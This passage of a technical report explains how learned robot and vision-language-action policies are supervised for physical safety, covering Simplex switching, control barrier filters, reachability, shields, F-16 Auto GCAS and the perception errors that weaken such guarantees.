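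The module also needs data on the robot's state and surroundings. To allow for measurement errors, Mehmood and colleagues replaced the single simulated path with the set of all positions each robot might reach. The calculation took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop for seven robots. When speeds are uncertain, the set grows as the prediction extends further ahead, because the stored plan is a fixed list of commands that does not correct for errors. A robot that needs a long manoeuvre to reach safety will therefore fail the check more often than one that can stop quickly. The method covers only errors of a known size, so if the sensors miss a glass wall, the check will pass plans that go through it.

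Phan and colleagues make a similar assumption about shape. Their rover has 32 distance sensors around its edge, and its safety depends on the assumption that no obstacle protrudes more than a centimetre between neighbouring beams. This is reasonable for the round obstacles in their simulation, which have radii of at least 25 centimetres, but it may not be for sharp corners, such as those of a table.

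The third assumption is that the module runs on time. If the policy keeps control until the module intervenes, a check that finishes one period late can let the robot hit the wall at about 1 m/s. Black-Box Simplex handles this better because it runs the stored plan whenever a check is late. Slow checks then reduce performance rather than safety, although the module must still send the stored commands on time.

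Simulating ahead can take a lot of computing time. The F-16 simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for a single aircraft, and the module makes a decision every two seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about seven seconds ahead between decisions. The aircraft start almost a minute from the centre of the circle, so this is probably too short to find a plan that takes them safely past each other. Running the simulations in parallel on several processors would help.

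### Handing control back

In the original Simplex architecture, a controller that had been overridden stayed disabled until a person switched it back on. This is sensible for a faulty software upgrade in a factory. But a learned policy may make one bad move and then perform well for an hour, so leaving it disabled would waste most of its ability.

Black-Box Simplex returns control to the policy as soon as a new plan passes the check. But when a fallback controller takes over at a boundary, returning control at the same boundary can cause rapid switching between the policy and the fallback. The robot at the wall would brake, cross back into the region where the policy may act, accelerate towards the wall and brake again. It would approach the wall jerkily without breaking any safety rule.

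A gap between the boundary for taking control from the policy and the boundary for returning it prevents rapid switching. Phan and colleagues' rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and needs 0.2 m to brake from that speed. At top speed, the fallback controller takes over if the next period would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 m. It brakes, turns to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives off. The policy regains control only when every sensor shows at least 0.81 m of free space. The extra 0.4 m guarantees the policy at least four periods, or 0.4 seconds, before the fallback controller can take over again.

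A second proposed rule simulates the policy for a number of periods and returns control only if the policy would not trigger another takeover in that time. Because this rule accounts for where the policy is heading, it can return control close to an obstacle if the policy is about to turn away. If the simulation is wrong, control may switch back and forth more often, but the robot stays safe because the takeover check still applies.

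SOTER returns control to the policy when the drone is in a state from which no command could take it out of the recoverable set within two checking periods. Desai and colleagues also require the fallback controller to reach such a state eventually, so the policy is sure to regain control. The programmer chooses the length of the checking period. A shorter period shrinks the region where the fallback controller stays in charge, which gives the policy more time in control but makes frequent switching more likely.

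None of these rules stops the policy from making the same mistake again. The rover's fallback controller took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs, and in those runs it was in control for nearly 16 seconds on average. Phan and colleagues used this time to retrain the policy. While the fallback controller drove, a separate program simulated what the policy would have done and penalised any action that would have triggered a takeover. They then tested the old and new policies without a supervisor from the same 1,000 starting positions. Runs that reached a takeover condition fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

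The safety guarantee survives this retraining because it does not depend on the policy, provided that the retraining program cannot modify the decision module.

### Switching rules that favour the policy

A rule based on the recoverable set can be too cautious. Miller and colleagues give another example with three states, in which the policy would always return safely from the second state but the fallback controller would crash. The second state is therefore not recoverable, so the rule never lets the policy enter it, even though leaving the policy in control throughout would be safe. A supervisor can avoid this excess caution only if it knows how the policy will behave, and Simplex was attractive mainly because it didn't require that knowledge.

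They use reinforcement learning to find a better rule. A neural network chooses between the two controllers in each period. It earns a reward of 1 whenever it chooses the untrusted controller, and receives a large penalty if the system becomes unsafe:

penalty = −r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

Here r_max is the largest reward available in one period, γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and *n* is the number of possible states. The formula makes the penalty large enough that one violation outweighs all the reward the network could collect. In the experiments, γ was 0.995 and the length of a run replaced *n*. For a run of 400 periods, the penalty is about −1,500, while the total reward cannot exceed 200.

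The researchers compared this learned rule with a standard one, which calculates all the states the system might reach and switches if any is unsafe. The untrusted controllers were conventional programs, not learned policies. The table shows how often each rule used the untrusted controller, averaged over 100 simulated runs, and how long a decision took in a separate test.

| Scenario | Use of untrusted controller, standard rule | Use, learned rule | Decision time, standard rule | Decision time, learned rule |
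|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 19.5% | 65.3% | 5 ms | 4 ms |
| Vehicle following a leader on a curve | 7.4% | 56.6% | 40 ms | 3 ms |
| The same, with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% | 97 ms | 3 ms |
| Aircraft following a leader past obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% | 193 ms | 4 ms |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 53.8% | 46.8% | 876 ms | 6 ms |

The learned rule used the untrusted controller more in three of the five scenarios. Its speed may be the greater advantage, because a robot that needs a decision every 100 milliseconds cannot wait 876 milliseconds for one.

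Neither rule allowed a violation in these runs. In a separate test with other starting conditions, the standard rule allowed one when a car was following another. This is odd, because Miller and colleagues say they used the recoverable set for that scenario. Perhaps the car started outside that set.

The safety guarantee applies to the best possible switching rule, but training finds only an approximation of it. Miller and colleagues tested the networks during training and chose among those that had turned out safe, and in one scenario they needed a larger network to get a safe one at all. A hundred runs without a violation show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3% of runs would be unsafe. The decision module is therefore another neural network that engineers have to trust on the basis of tests. They could add a conventional recoverable-set check behind it, but the policy would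 then lose the extra freedom that the learned rule gave it.

Maximising the policy's time in control is also a doubtful goal for a supervisor. When the researchers instead rewarded the network for keeping the car in position behind its leader, it used the untrusted controller only 5.6% of the time and the average distance between the cars hardly changed, so the fallback controller was apparently good enough for that task.

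### Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

Fighter aircraft provide a rare example of automatic takeover with a long service record. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies an F-16 away from the ground when its pilot does not. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, credits its development to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Lockheed Martin and NASA, and attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to the kind of accident the system is meant to prevent. Here the untrusted controller is the human pilot, who may have fainted under high acceleration, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target.

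According to AFRL, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain database to scan the ground around the aircraft's current and projected position, and begins a recovery at the last instant. In Simplex terms, it takes over close to the edge of the recoverable set. Acting earlier would add some margin, but fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would find frequent interruptions hard to tolerate.

The recovery itself is simple. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. The system detected an imminent crash, took control and rolled the aircraft upright, and the pilot survived.

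The latest count, reported in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, comes from the manufacturer. The head of Lockheed Martin Israel credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In May 2020, Defence Blog reported Lockheed Martin's count as 10 pilots and 9 aircraft. These figures are good evidence that late takeovers can work outside simulation, but they don't include the times the system took control from a pilot who was in no danger.

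Unlike a robot supervisor, Auto GCAS lets the untrusted controller, the pilot, override it. This makes sense because a conscious pilot may see something the terrain database lacks, and an unconscious pilot will not use the override. Giving a learned policy the same power would defeat the purpose of the supervisor.

Auto GCAS also depends on other equipment in the aircraft, which creates another possible common-cause failure. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V that did not yet have Auto GCAS disappeared off the island's east coast. The air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). Lawmakers pressed for faster installation, but a former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) warned against blaming the loss on the missing system. He explained that Auto GCAS takes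 its data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails.

Learned controllers now also fly the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that the X-62A carried out 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, with AI agents using live data from an infrared sensor. In a separate programme, an AI flew the aircraft through manoeuvres to evade simulated missiles. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* explains that human pilots took off, handed over control with a tablet computer and stood by to take it back. In those flights, the human pilot was the fallback for the machine, the reverse of Auto GCAS.

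## Correcting an action instead of stopping the robot

The supervisors in the previous section can only pass the policy's command on or replace it with the fallback controller's. If the policy commands a speed that is slightly too high, the robot may brake hard. A safety filter would only reduce the speed to the nearest safe value.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of these methods, describes a perfect filter as one that would change an action only if it would take the robot out of the largest possible recoverable set. The filter would need no knowledge of the task, and the policy would lose only dangerous actions. Nobody can compute such a filter for most real robots, so the methods below are all compromises. Filters for VLAs, including the one on the Franka arm, mostly use a control barrier function.

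### Limiting how fast the clearance shrinks

Let *x* be the robot's state and *a* the action the policy proposes. Huang and colleagues describe the robot's motion as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)a

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, f(x) is how it would change if the action were zero, and g(x) is how strongly each part of the action affects it. The barrier function h(x) measures the remaining clearance. It is positive while there is room, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. On the Franka arm, it comes from the gap between the ellipsoid around the gripper and the one around the obstacle.

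The clearance changes at the rate

ḣ = ∇h(x)ᵀ[f(x) + g(x)a]

where the gradient ∇h(x) lists how much h changes with each part of the state, and ᵀ means that each entry is multiplied by the matching entry in the brackets and the results are added up.

A filter could forbid h from ever falling, but the robot could then never approach anything. It could also do nothing until h reached zero, but the robot would then have to stop instantly. The barrier condition lies between these extremes:

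ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here α is any increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh, where the gain *k* has units of 1/s. The smaller the clearance, the more slowly it is then allowed to shrink.

To see that this keeps the robot safe, multiply h by e^(kt), where *t* is time. The product changes at the rate e^(kt)(ḣ + kh), which the condition keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never falls, so

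h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−kt)

and a robot that starts with some clearance always has some left.

The filter then looks for the action *u* that meets this condition and is closest to the policy's action *a*:

minimise ½‖u − a‖², subject to ∇h(x)ᵀ[f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

where ‖u − a‖ is the size of the change. This is a quadratic program, because it minimises a square under a constraint that is linear in *u*. Computers solve small ones quickly. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, measured 11 milliseconds for a filter with one constraint per obstacle.

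With a single constraint, there is even a formula. Write the constraint as cᵀu ≥ b, where c = g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) and b = −α(h(x)) − ∇h(x)ᵀf(x). If the policy's action already satisfies it, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise it sends

u = a + c(b − cᵀa)/‖c‖²

which is the policy's action, shifted just far enough in the direction that increases the clearance.

### A speed limit near a wall

Suppose a robot is 0.5 m from a wall and has to stay at least 0.2 m away. The policy commands its speed *v* towards the wall directly, and for now the robot reaches any commanded speed at once. The clearance is h = d − 0.2, where *d* is the distance to the wall in metres, and it shrinks at the rate *v*. With a gain of 2 per second, the barrier condition becomes

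−v ≥ −2(d − 0.2), so v ≤ 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6 m/s

If the policy commands a speed of 1.0 m/s toward the wall, the filter reduces it to 0.6 m/s, but it lets a command of 0.4 m/s through unchanged. If the policy also commands 0.5 m/s sideways, the filter leaves that part unchanged, because sideways motion doesn't change the distance to the wall.

The limit falls as the robot gets closer. If the policy keeps commanding full speed, the robot approaches the margin without reaching it. The remaining clearance is 0.3e^(−2t) metres, about 4 cm after one second and half a centimetre after two.

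In practice, a filter acts at intervals, and the robot must not use up its whole clearance within one interval. Hsu and colleagues' condition for this amounts to k < 1/Δt, where k is the gain and Δt is the interval, so a gain of 2 requires an interval shorter than half a second. A VLA that executes chunks of eight actions at 15 actions per second takes 0.53 seconds per chunk. If the filter set the speed only once per chunk, the robot would travel 32 cm at 0.6 m/s and end up 2 cm inside the margin.

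### When the brakes are too weak

Real robots can't change speed instantly. At 0.6 m/s, the robot loses 0.6 m of clearance per second, so with a gain of 2 its speed limit falls by 1.2 m/s every second. To stay within the limit, the robot has to brake at 1.2 m/s². If it can brake at only 1.0 m/s², it exceeds the limit immediately, and the proof above no longer applies.

In this case the robot can stop in time, because braking from 0.6 m/s takes 0.18 m and it has 0.30 m. But the same filter would also allow 1.5 m/s at a distance of 0.95 m. The robot needs 1.13 m to stop from that speed, so it would hit the wall at about 0.6 m/s. The filter would have approved every command up to the point where the robot could no longer carry them out.

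The function d − 0.2 describes the safe set, not the recoverable set, so it can be positive even when the robot is going too fast to stop. A function is a control barrier function only if, in every state where it is non-negative, the robot can take an action that meets the condition. The filter's guarantee depends on this requirement, which is easy to overlook because the quadratic program will run with any function.

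Lowering the gain is one fix. The braking needed to stay within the limit is the gain times the speed, so a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s and brakes of 1.0 m/s² needs a gain of at most 0.67. Its limit at 0.5 m from the wall would then be only 0.2 m/s. A better fix is to subtract the braking distance from the clearance:

h = d − 0.2 − v²/(2 × 1.0)

The action is now the acceleration, and full braking always satisfies the condition. Such a function is easy to find for a robot on a straight line, but Hsu and colleagues say that existing methods work only for restricted classes of systems and scale badly to complex robots.

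The function also covers only the parts of the robot that its designers included. Park and colleagues tested a filter in simulation with one stationary obstacle and gave the filter the obstacle's exact position at the start. Without the filter, 65% to 95% of runs ended in a collision, depending on the task. With it, 4% to 36% still did. The filter's model covered only the gripper, so contact by the rest of the arm probably explains some of the remaining collisions. *VLPSA* (2026) extends the barrier to the whole arm and whatever it is holding. All such filters also need to know where the obstacles are, which the next section covers.

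### Reachability, predictive filters and shields

Other filters differ from the barrier method in how much they compute beforehand. *Data-driven safety filters*, a 2023 review by Wabersich and colleagues, covers the first three methods below. Every guarantee in the table holds only if the model of the robot and its surroundings is right.

| Method | What it computes | What it guarantees | Main cost |
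|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | In each period, the nearest action that meets the barrier condition | The robot stays where h ≥ 0, if h is valid for that robot | Finding a valid h |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Beforehand, the largest recoverable set and the best evasive action in each state | The robot never leaves that set | Computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
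| Predictive safety filter | In each period, a complete backup plan whose first action is close to the policy's | A safe plan is always available | An optimisation in every period |
| Shield | Beforehand, the allowed actions in each state of a simplified model | The policy never enters a state from which it could be forced into failure | Reducing the world to a finite list of states |

**Hamilton-Jacobi reachability** treats safety as a game between the robot and a disturbance that tries to make it fail. Let m(x) be the clearance in state *x*, and F(x, u, d) the next state after action *u* and disturbance *d*, such as a gust of wind. Starting with V₀(x) = m(x), the computer repeats

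Vₙ₊₁(x) = min{ m(x), max over u of min over d of Vₙ(F(x, u, d)) }

Vₙ(x) is the smallest clearance the robot will have over the next *n* steps, given its best actions and the worst-case disturbance. Once increasing *n* no longer changes Vₙ, the recoverable states are exactly those whose converged value V(x) is ≥ 0.

For the robot with brakes of 1.0 m/s² and no disturbance, a state is recoverable if the distance to the wall is at least 0.2 + v²/2. The simple barrier was therefore too cautious near the wall, allowing only 0.6 m/s at 0.5 m when the robot could safely travel at 0.77 m/s. It was too lax further away, allowing 1.5 m/s at 0.95 m, where the safe limit was 1.22 m/s.

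The computer usually stores V on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables (a position and a speed for each joint), so it would need 10²⁸ points. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. A neural network can approximate V for larger systems, as the second network in *ShieldVLA* does, but Hsu and colleagues warn that a filter built on a learned V has no guarantee.

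The simplest way to use V is to switch to the best evasive action when the robot reaches the edge of the recoverable set, but this can cause the rapid switching described in the previous section. If V is smooth enough, it is a valid barrier function, so engineers can use it in the quadratic program to correct the action gradually.

**Predictive safety filters** search for a backup plan while the robot runs. They choose a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, … so as to

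minimise ‖u₀ − a‖², subject to every predicted state being safe and the last one being a state where the robot can stay safe indefinitely

The last state is often a standstill. The robot carries out only the first action, u₀, and then searches again. To allow for disturbances, the filter enlarges the forbidden region and shrinks the set of acceptable final states.

Black-Box Simplex also keeps a backup plan, but it can only accept or reject the policy's command. Suppose the robot is 0.5 m from the wall, moving at 0.6 m/s, and the policy commands an acceleration of 1.0 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds. The robot would then need 31 cm to stop, 1 cm more than it has. Black-Box Simplex would reject the command and follow its stored plan, which might be to brake. A predictive filter would instead reduce the acceleration to 0.87 m/s², which still lets the robot stop in time.

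Unlike reachability, this method covers only the states along one plan, so it can handle more variables. However, the computer has to solve a fairly large optimisation problem before each deadline.

**Shields** suit policies that choose from a short list of actions. For example, a drone on a grid of cells might use one unit of battery each turn, whether it moves to the next cell or hovers. Its battery must not run out before it reaches its landing pad. If the drone is four cells away with six units left, it may fly one cell further out, which leaves it five cells away with five units. It must then fly towards the pad every turn, because hovering once would leave it one unit short.

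Engineers calculate these lists in advance by working backwards from the drone's failure states. The shield then deletes the forbidden actions, and the policy selects its highest-ranked action from the rest. The result is exact for the grid, but the real drone may use two units in a headwind. A VLA that outputs small displacements doesn't have a short list of actions, so a shield works better one level up, where a planner chooses between "fetch", "wait" and "return to dock".

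### No safe action, or two that conflict

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s and is now 0.5 m away. With the same margin and gain as before, the limit on the robot's speed towards the person is

v ≤ 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) − 1 = −0.4 m/s

The speed is negative, so the robot has to back away at 0.4 m/s or faster. If its top speed in reverse is 0.25 m/s, no available action meets the condition. The quadratic program is then infeasible, meaning it has no solution.

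Constraints can also conflict when the robot could meet each of them separately. Suppose the robot can reverse fast enough, but a shelf is 0.3 m behind it. With the same margin and gain, the shelf constraint limits its reverse speed to 2 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.2 m/s. The other constraint requires it to reverse at 0.4 m/s or more, so no speed satisfies both.

A solver that finds no solution returns only an error, so the designers have to decide what the robot does next. If the software passed on the policy's original action, the filter would have no effect just when it was needed. Park and colleagues' filter stops the robot instead. They call this an emergency stop, but in this report's terms it is a protective stop, because no person triggers it. Stopping doesn't satisfy the condition either, and the person may still walk into the robot, but the robot's own motion doesn't add to the speed of any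 collision.

A second option is to soften the constraint. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for VLAs, describes a barrier filter with a slack variable ξ, which lets the robot break the condition at a price. A typical version is

minimise ½‖u − a‖² + ½ρξ², subject to ḣ + α(h) + ξ ≥ 0

where ρ sets how expensive violations are. This always has a solution if the limits on *u* leave any action at all. Engineers can also give each constraint its own price, so that the robot would rather bump into the shelf than the person.

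However, this kind of slack weakens the filter even when a safe action exists. In the wall example, where the limit is 0.6 m/s and the policy outputs 1.0 m/s, the optimal slack is ξ = 0.4/(1 + ρ). The robot therefore moves at 0.64 m/s with ρ = 9 and at 0.604 m/s with ρ = 99. The excess is small, but the filter no longer guarantees the limit, so it makes sense to try the strict version first and add slack only if that fails.

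When a predictive filter finds no new plan, the robot follows the rest of the previous one, as in Black-Box Simplex. This fails if something has violated the model's assumptions, such as a person moving faster than the assumed maximum speed.

### Stuck in front of an obstacle

A filter can also work as designed and still leave the robot stuck in front of an obstacle it could have gone around. Suppose the policy commands the robot to move straight ahead at 1.0 m/s and a box is in the way. Once the robot reaches the margin, it may not move any further forwards. Standing still changes the policy's action by 1.0 m/s. Moving sideways at 1.0 m/s would take the robot around the box, but it changes the action by √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 m/s. The filter therefore selects standing still, the smaller change. If the policy keeps giving the same command, the robot stays there indefinitely, which engineers call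 a deadlock.

If the box is slightly off-centre, the permitted part of the policy's action may carry the robot around the side. That works with a single rounded obstacle. In a corner or between two objects, the robot can slide along one surface until it meets the next, then stop.

English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, blame such failures on filters that consider only the next action. These filters react when a collision is imminent. By then, only a large correction can prevent it, and there may be no good way around. Filters that consider several actions at once can start the detour earlier. In a real-world test, LIBERO-Safety's filter corrected a whole action chunk, and the arm went around a fragile bottle and finished its task. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*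 (2026) instead uses a route to guide the quadratic program. Other filters only slow the robot along its planned path. The section on what overrides do to the policy covers them.

Assumptions about other people can cause a similar problem. If the filter assumes that anyone nearby might step in any direction at any time, there may be no safe way through a crowd, and the robot freezes. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Filters that narrow the assumptions, for example by predicting where a person is likely to walk, let the robot keep moving but protect less well against unlikely behavior.

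A deadlock is usually a harmless task failure for an arm over a table. But a delivery robot that freezes on a level crossing has stopped somewhere that won't stay safe, so its designers should not have counted standing still there as a safe state.

### Moving the filter inside the policy

Many VLAs generate actions by flow matching. The model starts with random numbers, one set for each action in the chunk, and refines them, typically in ten steps, until they form a usable movement. A conventional filter acts only on the finished movement. Two methods from 2026 instead apply barrier conditions during the refinement, so that the model can adjust the rest of the movement to each correction.

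*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* does this for π0, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, without retraining it. The method combines the clearances at all the steps of a chunk into a single barrier value. The lowest clearance would be the obvious choice, but it can change abruptly from one step of the chunk to another, which makes the optimisation harder. The method therefore uses a log-sum-exp function, a smooth substitute for the minimum. In its usual form, for clearances h₁ to h_N, this is

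h = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + … + e^(−κh_N))

where κ sets how closely it follows the minimum. The result is never above the lowest clearance, and at most ln(N)/κ below it. With ten steps and κ = 100 per metre (illustrative values), the robot would keep up to 2.3 cm more distance than necessary. The same optimisation also limits the speed of each joint and smooths out jerky movements.

The researchers ran more than 150 trials on a real SO-101 arm, with forbidden regions such as a plane above the table and a sphere:

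| Method | Runs without a violation | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| π0 with no filter | 15.0% | 75.0% |
| Baseline barrier method | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Barrier inside the action generation | 100.0% | 77.4% |

The perfect score is encouraging, but if a third of the trials used this method, it establishes only that fewer than about 6% of runs would be unsafe, with 95% confidence. The baseline may have been weak, because a barrier filter given the exact boundaries of a fixed region should not let the arm enter it in almost a third of runs.

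English and colleagues tested a similar idea with π0.5 in simulation. Their method predicts the gripper's path from the unfinished chunk and finds the smallest change to all ten actions that satisfies

Bⱼ ≥ (1 − γ)Bⱼ₋₁

at every step *j*, where B is the clearance and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of it that the robot may use up in one step. The robot avoided collisions in 82.8% of runs and completed the task in 81.6%. The filter from *VLSA*, which corrects one finished action at a time, achieved 77.9% and 68.1%. Planning the detour earlier thus helped with the task much more than with safety. The simulator supplied the obstacles' positions, so poor vision can't explain the collisions in the remaining 17% of runs.

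Moving the filter inside the policy removes most of its independence. The filter would fail the processor test given earlier because it runs in the same program as the model. It also depends on how the model generates actions, so a new version of the policy may need a new filter, and a policy that generates actions differently can't use it at all.

The guarantee in *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* also covers less, because it applies to the action chunk only while the model is generating it. While the arm carries out the chunk, someone can reach across the table or the arm can drift from its commanded path. An external filter that runs at its own rate could respond during that time, but the internal filter has to wait for the next chunk.

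Computing time may be less of an obstacle than it was. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, object that constraints inside the generation process still change the policy's behaviour and take so long to compute that they suit only simple systems or offline planning. English and colleagues report less than a millisecond per correction, although they model only the gripper and treat obstacles as spheres.

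The internal filter is best seen as an improvement to the policy. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, it reduces *F*, the rate at which the policy breaks a safety requirement, much as safety training does. The robot still needs an external supervisor to catch the violations the filter misses, but that supervisor should have to intervene less often.

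## What the supervisor can sense, and what it misses

The examples in the previous section assumed that quantities such as the distance to a wall were known. On a real robot, sensors and software have to measure them, and a filter's guarantee holds only for the state it receives. If the software places a bottle 10 cm to the left of its true position, the filter will keep the arm away from the wrong part of the table and may let it hit the bottle.

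### From camera image to constraint

The filter in *VLSA* needs several steps to turn a camera image into a barrier condition, and each can introduce an error.

It starts with a vision-language model (VLM), which answers questions about images. The VLM receives the robot's instruction and a picture of the scene, and has to name the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. The filter leaves out the real obstacle if the VLM names the wrong object, and leaves out the second obstacle if there are two. Each simulated test scene had only one added obstacle, so the results provide little evidence about scenes with two.

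An object detector then searches the image for the named object and draws a box around the best match. If there are two milk cartons on the table, it may pick the wrong one, and the later steps will measure that one.

Next, the software combines each pixel in the box with a depth reading to calculate a point in space:

p = T(d · K⁻¹(u, v, 1))

where (u, v) is the pixel, *d* is its depth, K describes the camera's optics, and T converts positions relative to the camera into positions relative to the robot. If T is wrong by one degree, a point a metre away shifts by 1.7 cm. Depth cameras also work poorly on glass and shiny metal, so such objects may produce few points or none.

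The resulting cloud of points includes some background, so the software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre and keeps the largest cluster of the rest. This can remove part of the obstacle. For example, a frying pan 24 cm across with a 20 cm handle, seen from above, would lose most of the handle.

Finally, the software fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining points. The pan's handle would stick out of it. For other shapes, the ellipsoid is too large. A cube with 20 cm sides gets a sphere almost 35 cm across, so the filter keeps the arm out of free space around the cube. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, represents the gripper, and the barrier condition keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

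*VLSA* proves that the gripper will not touch the obstacle, but the proof assumes that the VLM identified the right object, the clean-up was precise and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. In 1,600 simulated runs in which the robot could also rotate its gripper, it avoided collisions in 68.9% with the filter, compared with 17.1% without it. *VLSA* attributes the remaining collisions mainly to the perception steps, and some to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover. The filter can't reveal a perception error because its clearance value measures the gap between the two ellipsoids, which can stay positive while the gripper hits the handle of the pan.

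The final correction takes only about 0.4 milliseconds, but identifying obstacles with a VLM is too slow to repeat in every control period. Park and colleagues point out that such filters therefore typically identify obstacles only once, at the start of a run. They gave a filter the obstacle's exact initial position and then moved the obstacle during the run. The robot hit it in 71% of runs on average, only slightly below the 76% without a filter.

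### Sensors that detect only presence

Factories usually protect people with much simpler sensors. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a plane and measures how long the reflections take to return. If anything comes closer than a set distance, the scanner switches off its output signal, and the robot slows or stops. A light curtain is a row of parallel beams between two posts that triggers when something blocks one. Manufacturers sell scanners certified to performance level d and light curtains certified to level e.

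Certification is feasible partly because the sensor's job is narrow. Engineers can test whether a scanner detects a dark rod of a given thickness at a given distance, and the scanner can monitor its own electronics for faults. A test for recognising milk cartons is much harder to specify. The failure rates behind performance levels would also not account for the main problem, since a vision-language model can name the wrong object while all its hardware works correctly.

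Because these sensors are so simple, they can't identify what they detect. A scanner responds to a trolley as it does to a person, which causes false stops. A light curtain across a conveyor would stop the machine for every pallet, so engineers add sensors that suspend the curtain while a pallet passes. Coverage is also limited. A scanner mounted just above the floor detects ankles, but not a hand reaching across a table.

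These limits are often acceptable for protecting people, because mistaking a trolley for a person only wastes time. They matter more for an arm picking up a mug next to a wine bottle. The arm must touch the mug and avoid the bottle, but it can't distinguish them by distance alone. To protect the bottle, a supervisor has to recognise objects and predict how each action would affect them.

### Detecting danger and choosing a safe action

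Many VLAs start from random numbers, so the same images can produce different action chunks. A supervisor could generate several chunks and pick one that it predicts will be safe. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) investigated how good the prediction would have to be. It is a single-author workshop paper and all its experiments are simulations, but it separates two abilities that other studies often combine.

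The policy produced up to 16 candidate chunks, each with ten actions covering half a second. The supervisor first tested the chunk the policy would have executed anyway in an exact copy of the simulation. If the chunk broke no rule, the robot went ahead with it. Otherwise the supervisor simulated the other 15 and chose the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 were unsafe, it also tried two fallback motions: lifting the gripper by about 2 cm, and lifting it while moving slightly away from the nearest object that wasn't part of the task. The robot carried out five actions, and then the process repeated.

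The rules came mostly from SafeVLA-Bench, so pushing a bystander object more than 5 mm counted as a violation. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and LIBERO-Plus, a version with altered conditions, the share of safe runs rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points, depending on the policy and the tasks. For example, π0.5's share of safe runs rose from 70.5% to 94.0% on LIBERO-10, a suite of longer tasks, while its success rate fell from 88% to 83%. The gain was larger in a simulated kitchen (30.8 points), but most of it came from one task with a coffee machine.

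No real supervisor has an exact copy of the world, so Bolla also trained six neural networks, called critics, to predict whether a candidate would break a rule. The study scores them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect critic scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

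A critic can have a high AUROC and still be useless for choosing between actions. Suppose the gripper is beside a bottle in one situation, and 14 of 16 candidate actions are unsafe. In another, the table is nearly empty and only one of 16 is unsafe. A critic that assigns a danger score of 0.9 to every candidate in the first situation and 0.1 to every candidate in the second has an AUROC of 0.91 over all 32 candidates. But its AUROC within each situation is 0.5, because it gives all the candidates there the same score.

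Bolla's critics came close to this. The five critics that received the candidate scored between 0.778 and 0.864 over all situations together. The sixth received only the current state and also scored 0.864. When the other five ranked the 16 candidates within a single situation, their AUROC was only 0.551 to 0.560. Models that predict future positions or images did no better. One possible reason is that fewer than 4% of the situations in the training data contained both safe and unsafe candidates, so the critics had few examples in which the choice of candidate affected safety. All the examples also came from one policy.

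But a supervisor may not need to rank candidates. In more than 40% of the situations where π0.5's original chunk was unsafe, none of 64 candidates was safe. When Bolla skipped the ranking and tried the two fallback motions whenever the original chunk was unsafe, the share of safe runs came within 0.8 points of the full method on one suite and 3.5 points on the other. This supports the older Simplex approach of detecting danger and then switching to something simple. However, this version still used the exact simulator to detect danger and check the fallback motions, so it remains open whether a learned critic could do the same.

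### A few millimetres of error

Bolla then kept the exact simulator but gave it slightly wrong object positions. A median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial, a suite of shorter tasks, and 34% on LIBERO-10. The LIBERO-10 figure is quite uncertain because its range of plausible values includes zero.

Some of the losses came from the 5 mm rule itself. A wrong position can make it look as if a bottle has already moved 5 mm, so the supervisor doesn't count a real push as a new violation. Without this effect, the losses were 39% and 21%.

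The median can also hide the errors that matter most. One program that estimated positions from images had a median error of 0.56 mm for bystander objects, but a tenth of those errors exceeded 3.4 mm. The supervisor's safety gain was 6.5 percentage points smaller with this program than with artificial random errors of about the same median. For the objects involved in the task, a tenth of the program's errors exceeded 19.5 mm. In a quarter of all decisions, the program's errors made a rule appear already broken, so the supervisor could no longer enforce it.

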